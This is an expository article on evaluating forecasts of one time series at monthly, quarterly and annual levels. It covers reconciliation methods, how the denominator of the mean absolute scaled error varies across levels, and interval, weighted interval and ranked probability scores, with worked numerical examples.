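# Scoring probabilistic forecasts at several levels of temporal aggregation: scaled errors, interval scores and skill relative to base forecasts

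## Forecasting one series by month, quarter and year

A time series records one quantity at regular intervals, such as a hospital's monthly admissions or a shop's daily sales. Forecasters often predict the same series by month, quarter and year, then score each set of forecasts against what happened. A method can beat its rival on the monthly forecasts and lose to it on the annual ones. Its annual forecasts may really be worse, but the scoring formula may also behave differently on annual data, or the test may include too few years to show which method is better.

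Organisations want forecasts at several time scales because they make decisions at several. In their textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies*, Kolassa, Rostami-Tabar and Siemsen describe a regional warehouse whose manager decides on distribution every week, on replenishing stock every month and on purchasing once a year. These forecasts often come from different people. In *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies*, Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2015) note that long-range forecasts tend to rest on senior managers' judgement of the market, while short-range forecasts come from statistical models of past sales. They imagine a manufacturer that plans production from day-to-day forecasts of a stable market but plans investment from strategic forecasts of a boom.

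The disagreement remains even when one analyst runs one program on one set of data. Summing months into years smooths out seasonal swings and other variation within the year, so the trend stands out. A program that picks its model automatically may therefore fit a strong trend to the annual totals and almost none to the months. Summing also weakens persistence. If each month carries over a fixed fraction of the previous month's deviation from average, the carry-over between sums of k months is that fraction raised to the power k, as Neubauer and Filzmoser (2024) show in *Rediscovering Bottom-Up*. A monthly carry-over of 80% thus falls to about 51% from quarter to quarter and 7% from year to year. An annual model also has less data to learn from, since twenty years contain 240 months but only 20 annual totals. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) describes this as a choice between rich but noisy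 data and clean but scarce data.

### Levels, sums and base forecasts

Suppose the series has m observations a year at its finest scale, so that m = 12 for monthly data. Cut it into consecutive blocks of k observations and add up each block:

$$y^{[k]}_j=\sum_{t=(j-1)k+1}^{jk} y_t$$

This aggregation is non-overlapping, so every month falls into exactly one block. The number k is the aggregation level, and a year holds M_k = m/k blocks. Athanasopoulos and colleagues use only levels that divide m. For monthly data these are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which give 12, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 values a year. Five-month blocks would give 2.4 values a year, and most forecasting models cannot handle a seasonal pattern of that length. They also drop the oldest few observations where necessary, so that the last block ends with the latest observation. A "year" may therefore run from April to March.

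Sums make sense for flows such as sales or deaths. For stocks, such as an inventory, one would take the average or the last value instead, and Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Reconciliation in R*, provide software for both. The series together with its sums at several levels forms a temporal hierarchy. For quarterly data, a single matrix of ones and zeros, the summing matrix S, turns the four quarters into all seven values of the hierarchy. Each row of S has a one for every quarter that goes into the value named on the left:

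| Value | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half-year 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half-year 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Quarter 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarter 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarter 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Quarter 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Past data satisfy these sums automatically, and forecasts that also satisfy them are coherent. Base forecasts, which a forecaster makes separately at each level before any adjustment, are generally not coherent. Suppose the base forecasts are 10, 12, 9 and 11 for the quarters, 24 and 21 for the half-years, and 50 for the year. The quarters add up to 42 and the half-years to 45, but the annual forecast is 50.

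The easiest way to make the forecasts coherent is bottom-up forecasting, which adds up the forecasts for the shortest periods and discards the rest. The annual forecast becomes 42. *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models* (2026) does this with deaths, summing monthly forecasts to an annual total and converting the total into a mortality rate. Bottom-up forecasting keeps all the detail in the data, and Neubauer and Filzmoser proved that no linear unbiased method does better for one simple class of series. But it ignores the annual model, so it can miss a trend that is visible only in the annual totals.

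### Minimum trace reconciliation

Reconciliation means adjusting the base forecasts so that they become coherent, and most current methods use all levels to do it. The standard one comes from Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*. They worked on collections of series, such as products within a company, but the algebra carries over to one series and its sums:

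$$\tilde{y}_h = S\,(S'W_h^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W_h^{-1}\,\hat{y}_h$$

Here ŷ_h is the stack of base forecasts for the h-th year ahead (seven numbers for quarterly data), ỹ_h is the stack of reconciled forecasts, and S′ is S with rows and columns swapped. W_h is the covariance matrix of the base forecasts' errors. Its diagonal holds the errors' variances, and its other entries measure how far the errors move together. Everything to the right of the first S blends the seven base forecasts into four revised quarterly ones, and S then adds these up. Among all linear methods that keep unbiased forecasts unbiased, this one gives the smallest total error variance over the whole hierarchy. That total is the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the reconciled errors' covariance matrix, which gives the method its name.

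When W_h is diagonal, the method finds the coherent forecasts closest to the base forecasts, weighting each squared change by the inverse of that forecast's error variance, so unreliable forecasts move most. Forecasts that already add up therefore do not move at all, even if every one of them is far too high. *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) states more generally that minimum trace reconciliation changes forecasts only in response to their incoherence.

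The true W_h is unknown and hard to estimate. A full hierarchy for monthly data has 28 values a year, so the matrix has 784 entries, 406 of them distinct, but twenty years of data provide only twenty sets of errors. Athanasopoulos and colleagues therefore propose diagonal matrices, which leave out all correlation between the errors.

Structural weights set each value's error variance in proportion to the number of shortest periods it covers. For quarterly data, this gives (4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1) for the year, the two half-years and the four quarters. If the quarters' errors are uncorrelated and equally large, the variance of a sum grows in proportion to the number of quarters in it. These weights can be set without past errors, so they also work when the annual figure is a manager's guess.

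Variance weights use the forecasting models' past errors. The "series variance" version estimates one variance for each level from all its one-step-ahead errors. The "hierarchy variance" version estimates a separate variance for each position within the year, so the first half-year may differ from the second. This version is more flexible, but it has only one error per year for each estimate.

In a forecast for the coming year made from monthly data, the last month is twelve steps away, and its error will usually be larger than a one-step error. For this reason, Girolimetto, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation*, recommend using errors from forecasts made several steps ahead instead of one-step errors. Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues list further options that also estimate the correlations, usually shrinking them towards zero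 to make the estimates more stable.

In the quarterly example, structural weights give each quarterly forecast a variance of 1, each half-year forecast a variance of 2 and the annual forecast a variance of 4. The sum of the four quarters and the sum of the two half-years also have a variance of 4. The three candidate totals, 42, 45 and 50, are therefore treated as equally reliable, and the reconciled annual forecast is their simple average, 45.67.

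The half-years come next. For the first half, the quarterly forecasts sum to 22 and the direct forecast is 24, so the midpoint is 23. The midpoint for the second half is 20.5. Together these make 43.5, which is 2.17 below the figure for the year, so half of the shortfall is added to each. Any remaining difference between a half-year and the sum of its quarters is then divided between those quarters.

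| Period | Base | Bottom-up | Minimum trace, structural weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 50 | 42 | 45.67 |
| Half-year 1 | 24 | 22 | 24.08 |
| Half-year 2 | 21 | 20 | 21.58 |
| Quarter 1 | 10 | 10 | 11.04 |
| Quarter 2 | 12 | 12 | 13.04 |
| Quarter 3 | 9 | 9 | 9.79 |
| Quarter 4 | 11 | 11 | 11.79 |

Variance weights would change the result by giving less weight to models whose past errors varied more. If past errors put the annual forecast's variance at 16 instead of 4, with the other variances unchanged, that forecast would get one-fourth the weight of each of the other two totals, and the resulting forecast for the year would be 44.22.

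If the quarters turn out at exactly 10, 12, 9 and 11, reconciliation has cut the annual error from 8 to 3.67, but it has also raised the average quarterly error from zero to 0.92 and made the half-years slightly worse. The same adjustment therefore helps at one level and hurts at others, even before any scoring formula is applied. This is consistent with the theorem, repeated in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026), that minimum trace forecasts do at least as well as the base forecasts, because the theorem concerns expected squared error. On any particular outcome they can do worse, as Neubauer and Filzmoser note, and with a poor estimate of W_h they are not guaranteed to do as well even in expectation.

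### From single numbers to distributions

The forecasts so far have been point forecasts, which give a single number for each period. A predictive distribution instead assigns probabilities to all possible outcomes. Its mean is the average of those outcomes, weighted by probability. Its median has half the probability on either side, and the outcome has a 90% chance of being at or below its 90% quantile. The range between two quantiles is a prediction interval. The textbook chapter *A simple example* forecasts a week's demand with a bell-shaped (normal) distribution centred on 2,752 units, with a standard deviation of about 467. The 10% and 90% quantiles, 2,154 and 3,350, bound an 80% prediction interval.

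The mean and median of a bell curve are equal, but a spare part that sells in fewer than half of all months has a monthly median of zero and a mean above zero. A forecaster who must give one number therefore needs to know which of the two will score better. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the rule for the two most common scores, which is to forecast the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error.

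Means add up across levels, but quantiles generally do not. Take four independent quarters, each with a normal distribution of mean 10 and standard deviation 2. Their 90% quantiles are about 12.6 each and sum to 50.3, yet the 90% quantile of the year is only 45.1, because high and low quarters partly cancel. In a coherent probabilistic forecast, the quarters must sum to the year in every possible scenario. One way to produce such a forecast is to draw many scenarios from the base distributions and reconcile each with the formula above. Another is to condition the joint distribution on the levels adding up. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2025) notes that, for normal distributions, this coincides with minimum trace.

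### Steps ahead and outcomes to score

"One step ahead" means one period ahead at the given level, which is a month at k = 1 and a year at k = 12. A level with M_k values a year needs forecasts from M_k(h − 1) + 1 to M_k·h steps ahead to cover the h-th year ahead (*Enhancing Forecasts Using Real-Time Data Flow and Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation*, 2024). For example, the first year needs monthly forecasts 1 to 12 steps ahead and an annual forecast one step ahead, and the second needs monthly forecasts 13 to 24 steps ahead and an annual forecast two steps ahead.

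Errors usually grow with the forecast horizon. In the weekly demand example, their standard deviation rises from 467 at one step to 480 at two and 504 at three. Because of this growth, two legitimate ways of comparing scores across levels measure different things. Comparing one-step scores sets next month against the whole of next year. Comparing scores over the same calendar year sets an average over near and distant months against one annual figure.

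The number of outcomes differs too. A one-year test period contains twelve monthly outcomes and one annual outcome, and with one outcome an 80% prediction interval will have been right either always or never. Longer tests help less than one might hope. Athanasopoulos and colleagues tested their methods on 1,428 monthly series from the M3 competition, a forecasting contest whose results appeared in 2000, and held back the last 18 months of each:

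| Length of period | Level k | Values in one year | Outcomes scored per series in the M3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1 | 12 | 18 |
| Two months | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Quarter | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Four months | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Half-year | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Year | 12 | 1 | 1 |

An 18-month horizon contains only one whole year, so the annual outcome covers only the first 12 months. The monthly average also includes months 13 to 18, which are the furthest ahead and probably the hardest to forecast. Averaging scores over a large collection of series compensates for having only one annual outcome in each, but it does little to help someone with a single series choose a method.

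Forecasters usually test a model on a single series by repeating the test from successive start dates. Svetunkov (2025) notes in *Rolling Origin* that in a test from one fixed date, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor model look good. The forecaster fits the model to the data up to a date called the origin, forecasts from there and records the errors, then moves the origin forward by one observation and repeats the process. In Svetunkov's example, a series of 25 observations with origins from the 15th to the 22nd gives eight forecasts each at one, two and three steps ahead. Running the origins from the 17th to the 24th instead leaves more data for the first fit, but the last two origins have too few observations after them to check the longer forecasts, so the counts are eight, seven and six. The fitting sample can grow with each move or stay the same length by dropping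 its oldest observation.

In a temporal hierarchy, the forecaster must also decide how far to move the forecast origin each time. If it moves one year at a time through ten years of held-back monthly data, the test yields 120 monthly outcomes and ten annual ones. Moving it one month at a time yields 109 annual outcomes, but neighbouring totals then share eleven of their twelve months, and one unusual month can affect twelve totals.

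## Mean absolute scaled error and what its denominator does at each level

An average error of 15 units is excellent for a product that sells 2,000 units a month and poor for one that sells 30. To compare accuracy across such series, forecasters divide the errors by some measure of the size of the data. The obvious choice is the outcome itself, which gives percentage errors. The average of their absolute values is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which is easy to explain but fails on many ordinary series.

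MAPE divides by the outcome, so it is undefined when an outcome is zero. In *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a simulation study that compares Google's forecasting model TimesFM-3 with classical methods, every intermittent series (one with many periods of no demand) contained a zero, so MAPE was undefined for the whole group. Dividing by the average of the forecast and the outcome avoids this, but then every positive forecast scores 200% when the outcome is zero, whether the forecast was 100 or 1,000.

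MAPE also gives too much weight to small outcomes. The textbook chapter *Error measures* illustrates this with rolls of a die. The average roll is 3.5, and forecasting 3.5 every time gives an expected MAPE of 71%. Forecasting 2 every time gives 52%, so a forecaster can lower the expected MAPE by forecasting well below the average.

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) as a replacement. They applied four simple forecasting methods to an M3 competition series, Disney's monthly stock returns, and monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers. The returns and the sales contain exact zeros, and some returns are negative. The M3 series repeats the same value in consecutive periods, so a measure that divides each error by the naive forecast's error for the same period can divide by zero. Of the measures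 they tabulated, only MASE worked for all three series.

### Calculating the score

A naive forecast repeats an earlier value of the series. MASE compares the errors of the forecasts under test with the errors that a naive forecast would have made in the past. With past data y₁ to y_T and n outcomes after the forecast origin, the formula is:

$$\mathrm{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|y_{T+i}-\hat y_{T+i}|}{\frac{1}{T-\ell}\sum_{t=\ell+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-\ell}|}$$

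The naive forecast repeats the value from ℓ periods earlier, where ℓ is the lag. In quarterly data, the forecast with ℓ = 1 is the previous quarter's value. With ℓ = 4, it is the value from the same quarter of the previous year, known as the seasonal naive forecast.

Take the quarterly forecasts of 10, 12, 9 and 11 from the earlier example and give them three years of history and a set of outcomes:

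| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 9 | 36 |
| Year 2 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 39 |
| Year 3 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 41 |
| Year 4, forecast | 10 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 42 |
| Year 4, outcome | 11 | 13 | 8 | 12 | 44 |

Each quarterly forecast misses by 1. In the past, the average absolute change in the series was 2.73 from one quarter to the next and 1.125 from one quarter to the same quarter a year later. The quarterly MASE is therefore 0.37 with ℓ = 1 and 0.89 with ℓ = 4. The bottom-up forecast for the year, 42, misses by 2. The annual totals rose by 3 and then by 2, an average of 2.5, so the annual MASE is 0.80. (The direct annual forecast of 50 would have scored 2.40.) The same four quarterly forecasts therefore score slightly better at the annual level than at the quarterly level if the quarterly MASE uses ℓ = 4, but much worse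 if it uses ℓ = 1.

A MASE of 2 with ℓ = 1 means the errors are about twice as large as the naive method's past one-step errors. It does not mean the naive method would have done better over the test period, because the denominator contains only one-step errors, while the numerator often includes forecasts many steps ahead, which are harder. Good methods can therefore score well above 1. *Error measures* cites a 2011 study of tourism data with MASE values of 1.38 for monthly, 1.43 for quarterly and 2.28 for yearly data.

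This also explains how a naive forecast can have a MASE other than 1. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026), for example, includes the seasonal naive method among the forecasts it compares. That method's errors in the test period go into the numerator, while the denominator comes only from the training data.

According to *Error measures*, forecasters often mistakenly take the denominator from the test period. The function mase() does so by default, unless the user supplies a training error, according to the documentation hosted by Quantargo. The resulting score is defensible, but it differs from one scaled by the training error. It also cannot be calculated for a test with one annual outcome, because there is no earlier test outcome to subtract.

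### Which naive forecast to divide by

Hyndman and Koehler used ℓ = 1. Hyndman's later textbook with Athanasopoulos (section *Evaluating forecast accuracy*) keeps that lag for non-seasonal series and uses the seasonal lag for seasonal ones. *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) makes the same recommendation, citing the organisers of the M4 forecasting competition. A monthly series with a strong summer peak changes a lot from month to month, so its denominator is large when ℓ = 1. Any sensible method can predict those seasonal changes, so almost every method gets a misleadingly low scaled error.

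Current practice varies in the lag used for the denominator. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses the seasonal lag, which is 12 for monthly data. *Hopformer* (2026) uses 24 for hourly data (one day) and 7 for daily data (one week). In the software package mlr3forecast, the user chooses the lag.

Studies of temporal hierarchies also differ in their choice of denominator. Athanasopoulos and colleagues used the seasonal denominator. Corani, Azzimonti and Rubattu (2022), in *Probabilistic Reconciliation of Count Time Series*, used the one-step denominator, although they summed their monthly series to the same levels. The two denominators are equal for annual totals, where a season is one period long, but can differ greatly for months and quarters. The choice doesn't affect the comparisons that Corani and colleagues published, because they report only proportional differences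 between two methods on the same series, and the denominator cancels. It would matter a great deal when comparing monthly MASEs between the two studies.

### A separate denominator for each level

A study calculates a new denominator at each aggregation level from the past sums at that level, whichever lag it uses. How much the denominator grows from months to years depends on the kind of series.

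Suppose a monthly series is a random walk, in which each month equals the previous month plus an unpredictable change with mean zero and variance σ². This is a reasonable first model for many economic series. Athanasopoulos and colleagues summarise earlier work in which a random walk, or a closely related model, adequately described the annual totals of several macroeconomic variables. Under this model, the best forecast for every future month is the latest month's value, and the best forecast for the next k-month sum is k times that value.

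The naive forecast's error at level k is the difference between two neighbouring sums. For k = 3, this difference contains five monthly changes with weights 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, and the squares of the weights add up to 19. The optimal forecast's error contains only the three changes after the origin, with weights 3, 2 and 1, whose squares add up to 14. For general k, the variances are:

$$\text{naive: }\frac{k(2k^2+1)}{3}\,\sigma^2 \qquad\qquad \text{optimal: }\frac{k(k+1)(2k+1)}{6}\,\sigma^2$$

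If the monthly changes follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute error is about 0.80 times the standard deviation in both cases. With a long history behind the denominator, the expected MASE one step ahead is then the ratio of the standard deviations:

$$\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)(2k+1)}{2(2k^2+1)}}$$

The mean absolute scaled error is 1.00 for months, 0.91 for two-month periods, 0.83 for four-month periods and 0.75 for years. The forecasts are optimal at every level, so the fall does not reflect better forecasting. The error falls because the naive annual forecast repeats last year's total, much of which is out of date, while the optimal forecast starts from last December's value.

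The gap widens if the scores cover the same calendar year at every level. The error variance for a month h steps ahead is hσ², so that month's expected MASE is √h, and the average over months 1 to 12 is 2.44. The year is still a single step ahead, so the same optimal forecasts have an expected MASE of 0.75 at the annual level.

A seasonal denominator changes the picture again. A random walk has no seasons, but a program that sets ℓ from the data's frequency will use the seasonal lag anyway. The same kind of calculation gives the following expected values:

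| Length of period | ℓ = 1, next period only | ℓ = 1, whole next year | Seasonal ℓ, next period only | Seasonal ℓ, whole next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 1.00 | 2.44 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Two months | 0.91 | 1.95 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Quarter | 0.86 | 1.61 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Four months | 0.83 | 1.39 | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Half-year | 0.79 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Year | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

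The seasonal denominator makes the annual forecasts look worst instead of best at one step ahead. Over a full-year horizon, the scores are nearly equal across levels, because the seasonal denominator measures change over about a year at every level and the forecasts also reach up to a year ahead. For series of this kind, a seasonal lag with a full-year horizon is the fairest of the four set-ups.

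In a white noise series, each month is an independent draw around a fixed mean, and the best forecast is always that mean. The forecast's error variance for a k-month sum is kσ², while the difference between two such sums has variance 2kσ². The expected MASE is therefore 1/√2, or about 0.71, at every level and horizon, with either lag.

Steady growth makes MASE differ more between levels than a random walk does. Suppose sales rise by 1 unit a month, with independent monthly noise of standard deviation 5, and the forecaster knows the trend. With ℓ = 1, the expected monthly MASE is about 0.70, since most of the change from one month to the next is noise. Annual totals rise by 144 units a year, and the mean absolute error of the annual forecast is only about 14 units, so the annual MASE is about 0.10. Using the seasonal lag lowers the monthly MASE to about 0.33, still more than three times the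 annual one.

### Which comparisons hold

At a single level, all methods that forecast the same series share a denominator, so the ratio of their MASEs equals the ratio of their mean absolute errors, and any difference in MASE comes from the forecasts. In the random walk example, the lowest expected MASE achievable from the annual totals alone is about 0.97, while adding up optimal monthly forecasts gives 0.75. This 22% reduction is an improvement in accuracy that comes from knowing the December value of the series.

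Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that MASE fits the standard statistical test of whether two methods are equally accurate, while several other criteria do not. The test needs a series of outcomes, so it helps little when only one or two annual outcomes are available.

Hyndman and Koehler proposed the score for comparing different series at the same level. This works if the lag and horizon are the same for every series, but a low value may still mean only that a series has a strong trend. Averaging the score over many series also means averaging ratios, a further problem that is better discussed with skill scores.

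Raw MASE values from different levels do not show at which level the forecasts are better. For the M3 monthly series, for instance, Athanasopoulos and colleagues report that base forecasts from exponential smoothing have a MASE of about 1.1 for years and 0.9 for months. The annual forecasts may have been weaker, but a reader cannot tell from these two values alone. The reader would also need a reference value for each level, such as the score of a simple method over the same test periods, or the score of the optimal forecast if the data are simulated.

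### Too few years in the denominator

These calculations assume a long history, but many real series are short, and the annual denominator is the first to become unreliable. The car-part and syphilis series that Corani and colleagues used average about four years. Holding back the last year of a four-year series for testing leaves three annual totals, so the denominator averages only two differences.

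If the data are white noise and there are only three annual totals, the denominator falls below half its long-run value about one time in five, which more than doubles the MASE. A denominator that is too small raises the score more than one that is too large by the same amount lowers it, so the expected annual MASE of an optimal forecast rises from 0.71 to about 1.18. At the monthly level, the same three years supply 24 seasonal differences, and the expected MASE is only about 0.73. A forecaster comparing the two levels could easily conclude that the annual model needs work, even though no model could do better. With only two annual totals, the denominator is based on a single difference, and the expected MASE is infinite for normally distributed data.

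Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, found that scaled errors were highly skewed across 412 product series from a consumer-goods manufacturer. They attribute such outliers to small denominators, which are most likely in short series. They argue against trimming the extreme values because trimming a skewed distribution biases the average.

Another option is to divide by the average of the series, which is less likely to be close to zero. But this suits only series whose average is stable over time, and Davydenko and Fildes still found outliers. The denominator can also use every pair of 12-month totals a year apart, whatever month they start in. Three years of monthly data then give 13 differences instead of two, though the 13 overlap heavily. When the only question is which of two methods did better on one series, it is safest to compare their mean absolute errors directly,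 without a denominator.

### Constant and mostly zero series

If the past values never change, the denominator is zero. In *Hopformer*, the MASE of such a series is undefined. *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?* (2026) instead adds a small constant to every denominator, so the MASE is always defined but can be absurdly large. With a constant of one millionth, missing a previously flat series by one unit gives a MASE of a million, and that series will dominate the collection's average. Intermittent series cause a milder version of this problem, as *fev-bench* notes, because the denominator can come close to zero without reaching it.

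Aggregation can cause or remove problems with the MASE denominator. A spare part that sells exactly two units a year, in different months each time, has a usable monthly denominator, but its annual total never changes, so its annual denominator is zero and its annual MASE is undefined. In another series, demand may be so rare that most monthly differences are zero, while the annual totals vary enough to give a stable denominator. A study that drops undefined cases may therefore average monthly and annual MASE over different sets of series. To compare results between levels, it should keep only the series with a usable denominator at every level and report how many it dropped.

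### Medians and squared errors

Dividing by a constant does not change which forecast is best, so the median minimizes expected MASE, as it does expected absolute error. The medians of skewed distributions usually do not add up to the median of their total, so Kolassa (2022), in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?*, accepts MASE for coherent forecasts only when the predictive distributions are symmetric. Corani and colleagues used the median of each predictive distribution as the point forecast when computing MASE.

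For slow-moving products, the best monthly forecast by this standard can be useless. *Error measures* gives the example of demand that follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for counts, with a mean of 0.6 units a month. The median is zero, and forecasting zero every month gives an average absolute error of 0.60, against 0.66 for forecasting the mean. If the months are independent, annual demand has a mean of 7.2. The sum of the twelve zero forecasts then has an average absolute error of 7.2, against about 2.1 for the sum of the twelve means. MASE would therefore rank the zero forecasts ahead of the means for monthly demand but behind them for annual demand.

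Squared errors avoid this, because the mean minimises them and means add up. The squared counterpart of MASE is the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), which the web page *Measures of forecasting accuracy* sets out with a one-step naive benchmark. With a general lag, it is:

$$\mathrm{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_{T+i}-\hat y_{T+i})^2}{\frac{1}{T-\ell}\sum_{t=\ell+1}^{T}(y_t-y_{t-\ell})^2}}$$

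RMSSE has the same difficulty across levels. For the random walk with ℓ = 1 and a long history, its one-step value again falls from 1.00 for months to 0.75 for years, but here the changes need not be normally distributed. For monthly forecasts over the whole next year, RMSSE is about 2.55.

It is also more sensitive to unusual periods. In another example from *Error measures*, a constant forecast of 11 misses each of ten outcomes by 1. Changing one outcome from 10 to 20 raises the mean absolute error from 1 to 1.8 and the mean squared error from 1 to 9. An outlier in the training data has the opposite effect, because it inflates the denominator and so lowers the scaled error of every later forecast. One unusual year is enough to do this when the denominator contains only two annual differences.

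Both scores use only one forecast value per period. An annual forecast of 42 gets the same MASE whether the forecaster considered 30 quite possible or very unlikely. *fev-bench* therefore adds a scaled quantile loss, which scores forecasts of nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and divides by the same seasonal denominator. For the 50% quantile, this loss is the MASE of the median forecast, and the denominator affects the other eight quantiles in the same way.

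## Interval scores, coverage and scores for whole distributions

Two forecasters both expect a shop to sell 42 units next year, but one gives a 90% prediction interval of 37 to 47 and the other gives 39 to 43. The interval score compares such intervals. For an outcome y and an interval from l to u that should contain it with probability 1 − α, the score is:

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha(l,u;y)=(u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf 1\{y<l\}+\frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf 1\{y>u\}$$

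The symbol **1**{·} equals one when the condition in braces holds and zero otherwise. Lower scores are better. A 90% interval has α = 0.1, so its score is its width plus 20 times any distance by which the outcome falls outside it.

| Outcome for the year | Interval 37 to 47 | Interval 39 to 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10 | 4 |
| 44 | 10 | 4 + 20 × 1 = 24 |
| 49 | 10 + 20 × 2 = 50 | 4 + 20 × 6 = 124 |

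Which interval scores better in the long run depends on how uncertain annual sales are. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with mean 42 and standard deviation 3.04. The wide interval then contains 90% of outcomes and the narrow one 47%. Over many years, the wide interval's score averages about 12.5 and the narrow one's about 24.7.

### Why the score rewards honest intervals

A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. The interval score, for which lower values are better, is proper because of how it balances width against misses. Raising the upper end of a 90% interval by one small unit always adds one unit to the score for the extra width, but it subtracts 20 units if the outcome lies above the interval. The expected reduction is therefore 20 times the probability of such an outcome. Raising the upper end improves the expected score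 if this probability exceeds 5%, and lowering it does so if the probability is below 5%. The best upper end is therefore the forecaster's own 95% quantile, and by the same reasoning the best lower end is the 5% quantile.

A fixed penalty for each miss would not work, because forecasters would then give their narrowest intervals when they knew least. With a penalty of 20 and a normal distribution whose standard deviation exceeds about 8, the interval with the lowest expected score has zero width, because widening it adds more to the score than it removes in expected penalties.

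The interval score is also called the Winkler score, after Winkler's *A decision-theoretic approach to interval estimation* (1972). In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the idea to that paper and to a 1968 paper by Dunsmore. They derive the score from a general family of proper scores for quantiles and give it a minus sign, so higher is better in their tables. Most recent work treats lower as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

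### From one interval to a whole distribution

An interval forecast is a pair of quantile forecasts, and the usual score for a single quantile is the pinball loss. For a forecast q of the quantile at level τ, it is:

$$\rho_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q\\(1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q\end{cases}$$

A forecast of the 95% quantile thus has a loss of 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds it and 0.05 for each unit by which the outcome falls below it. The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the interval, multiplied by 2/α. For the interval from 39 to 43 and an outcome of 44, the losses are 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 at the lower end and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 at the upper end. Multiplying their sum, 1.20, by 2/α = 20 gives 24, as in the table.

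Forecasters who publish several intervals can combine their scores. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a US project called the COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected a median and 11 intervals from each team. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain the weighted interval score that the project used. For a median m and K intervals, it is:

$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}(l_k,u_k;y)\right)$$

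Suppose the forecaster with the wide interval also gives a median of 42 and a 50% interval of 40 to 44, and the outcome is 44. The median contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1, the 50% interval contributes 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the 90% interval contributes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Dividing the total by 2.5 gives a score of 1.0. *EpiFlow* (2026), which forecasts disease from wastewater, calls this score the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting.

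With more and more evenly spaced quantiles, the weighted interval score approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\big)^2dx=2\int_0^1\rho_\tau(q_\tau,y)\,d\tau$$

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than x, and q_τ is the quantile at level τ. The first integral measures the gap between the forecast distribution and a step from zero to one at the actual outcome. The second averages the pinball loss over all quantiles and doubles it. For the normal distribution in the example, the CRPS at an outcome of 44 is 1.22, so the score of 1.0 from five quantiles was only a rough approximation. With the Forecast Hub's 23 quantiles, Bracher and colleagues found that the two scores agreed almost perfectly across 26 influenza models.

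A forecast that puts all its probability on one number has a CRPS equal to its absolute error. The score is therefore in the same units as the data, and forecasters can use it to compare point forecasts with full distributions. The energy score extends the CRPS to several quantities at once.

For counts, the integral becomes a sum over whole numbers, called the ranked probability score. Comiskey (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, writes it as:

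$$\mathrm{RPS}(F,y)=\sum_{z=0}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{z\ge y\}\big)^2$$

This score fixes the problem with slow-moving products, where a forecast of zero minimised MASE for each month but not for the year. The true distribution now has a lower, and so better, expected score than a confident forecast of zero at both levels. If monthly demand is Poisson with mean 0.6, forecasting that distribution gives an expected score of 0.38, compared with 0.60 for the confident zero. For the year, the Poisson distribution with mean 7.2 gives 1.50, compared with 7.2 for the confident zero.

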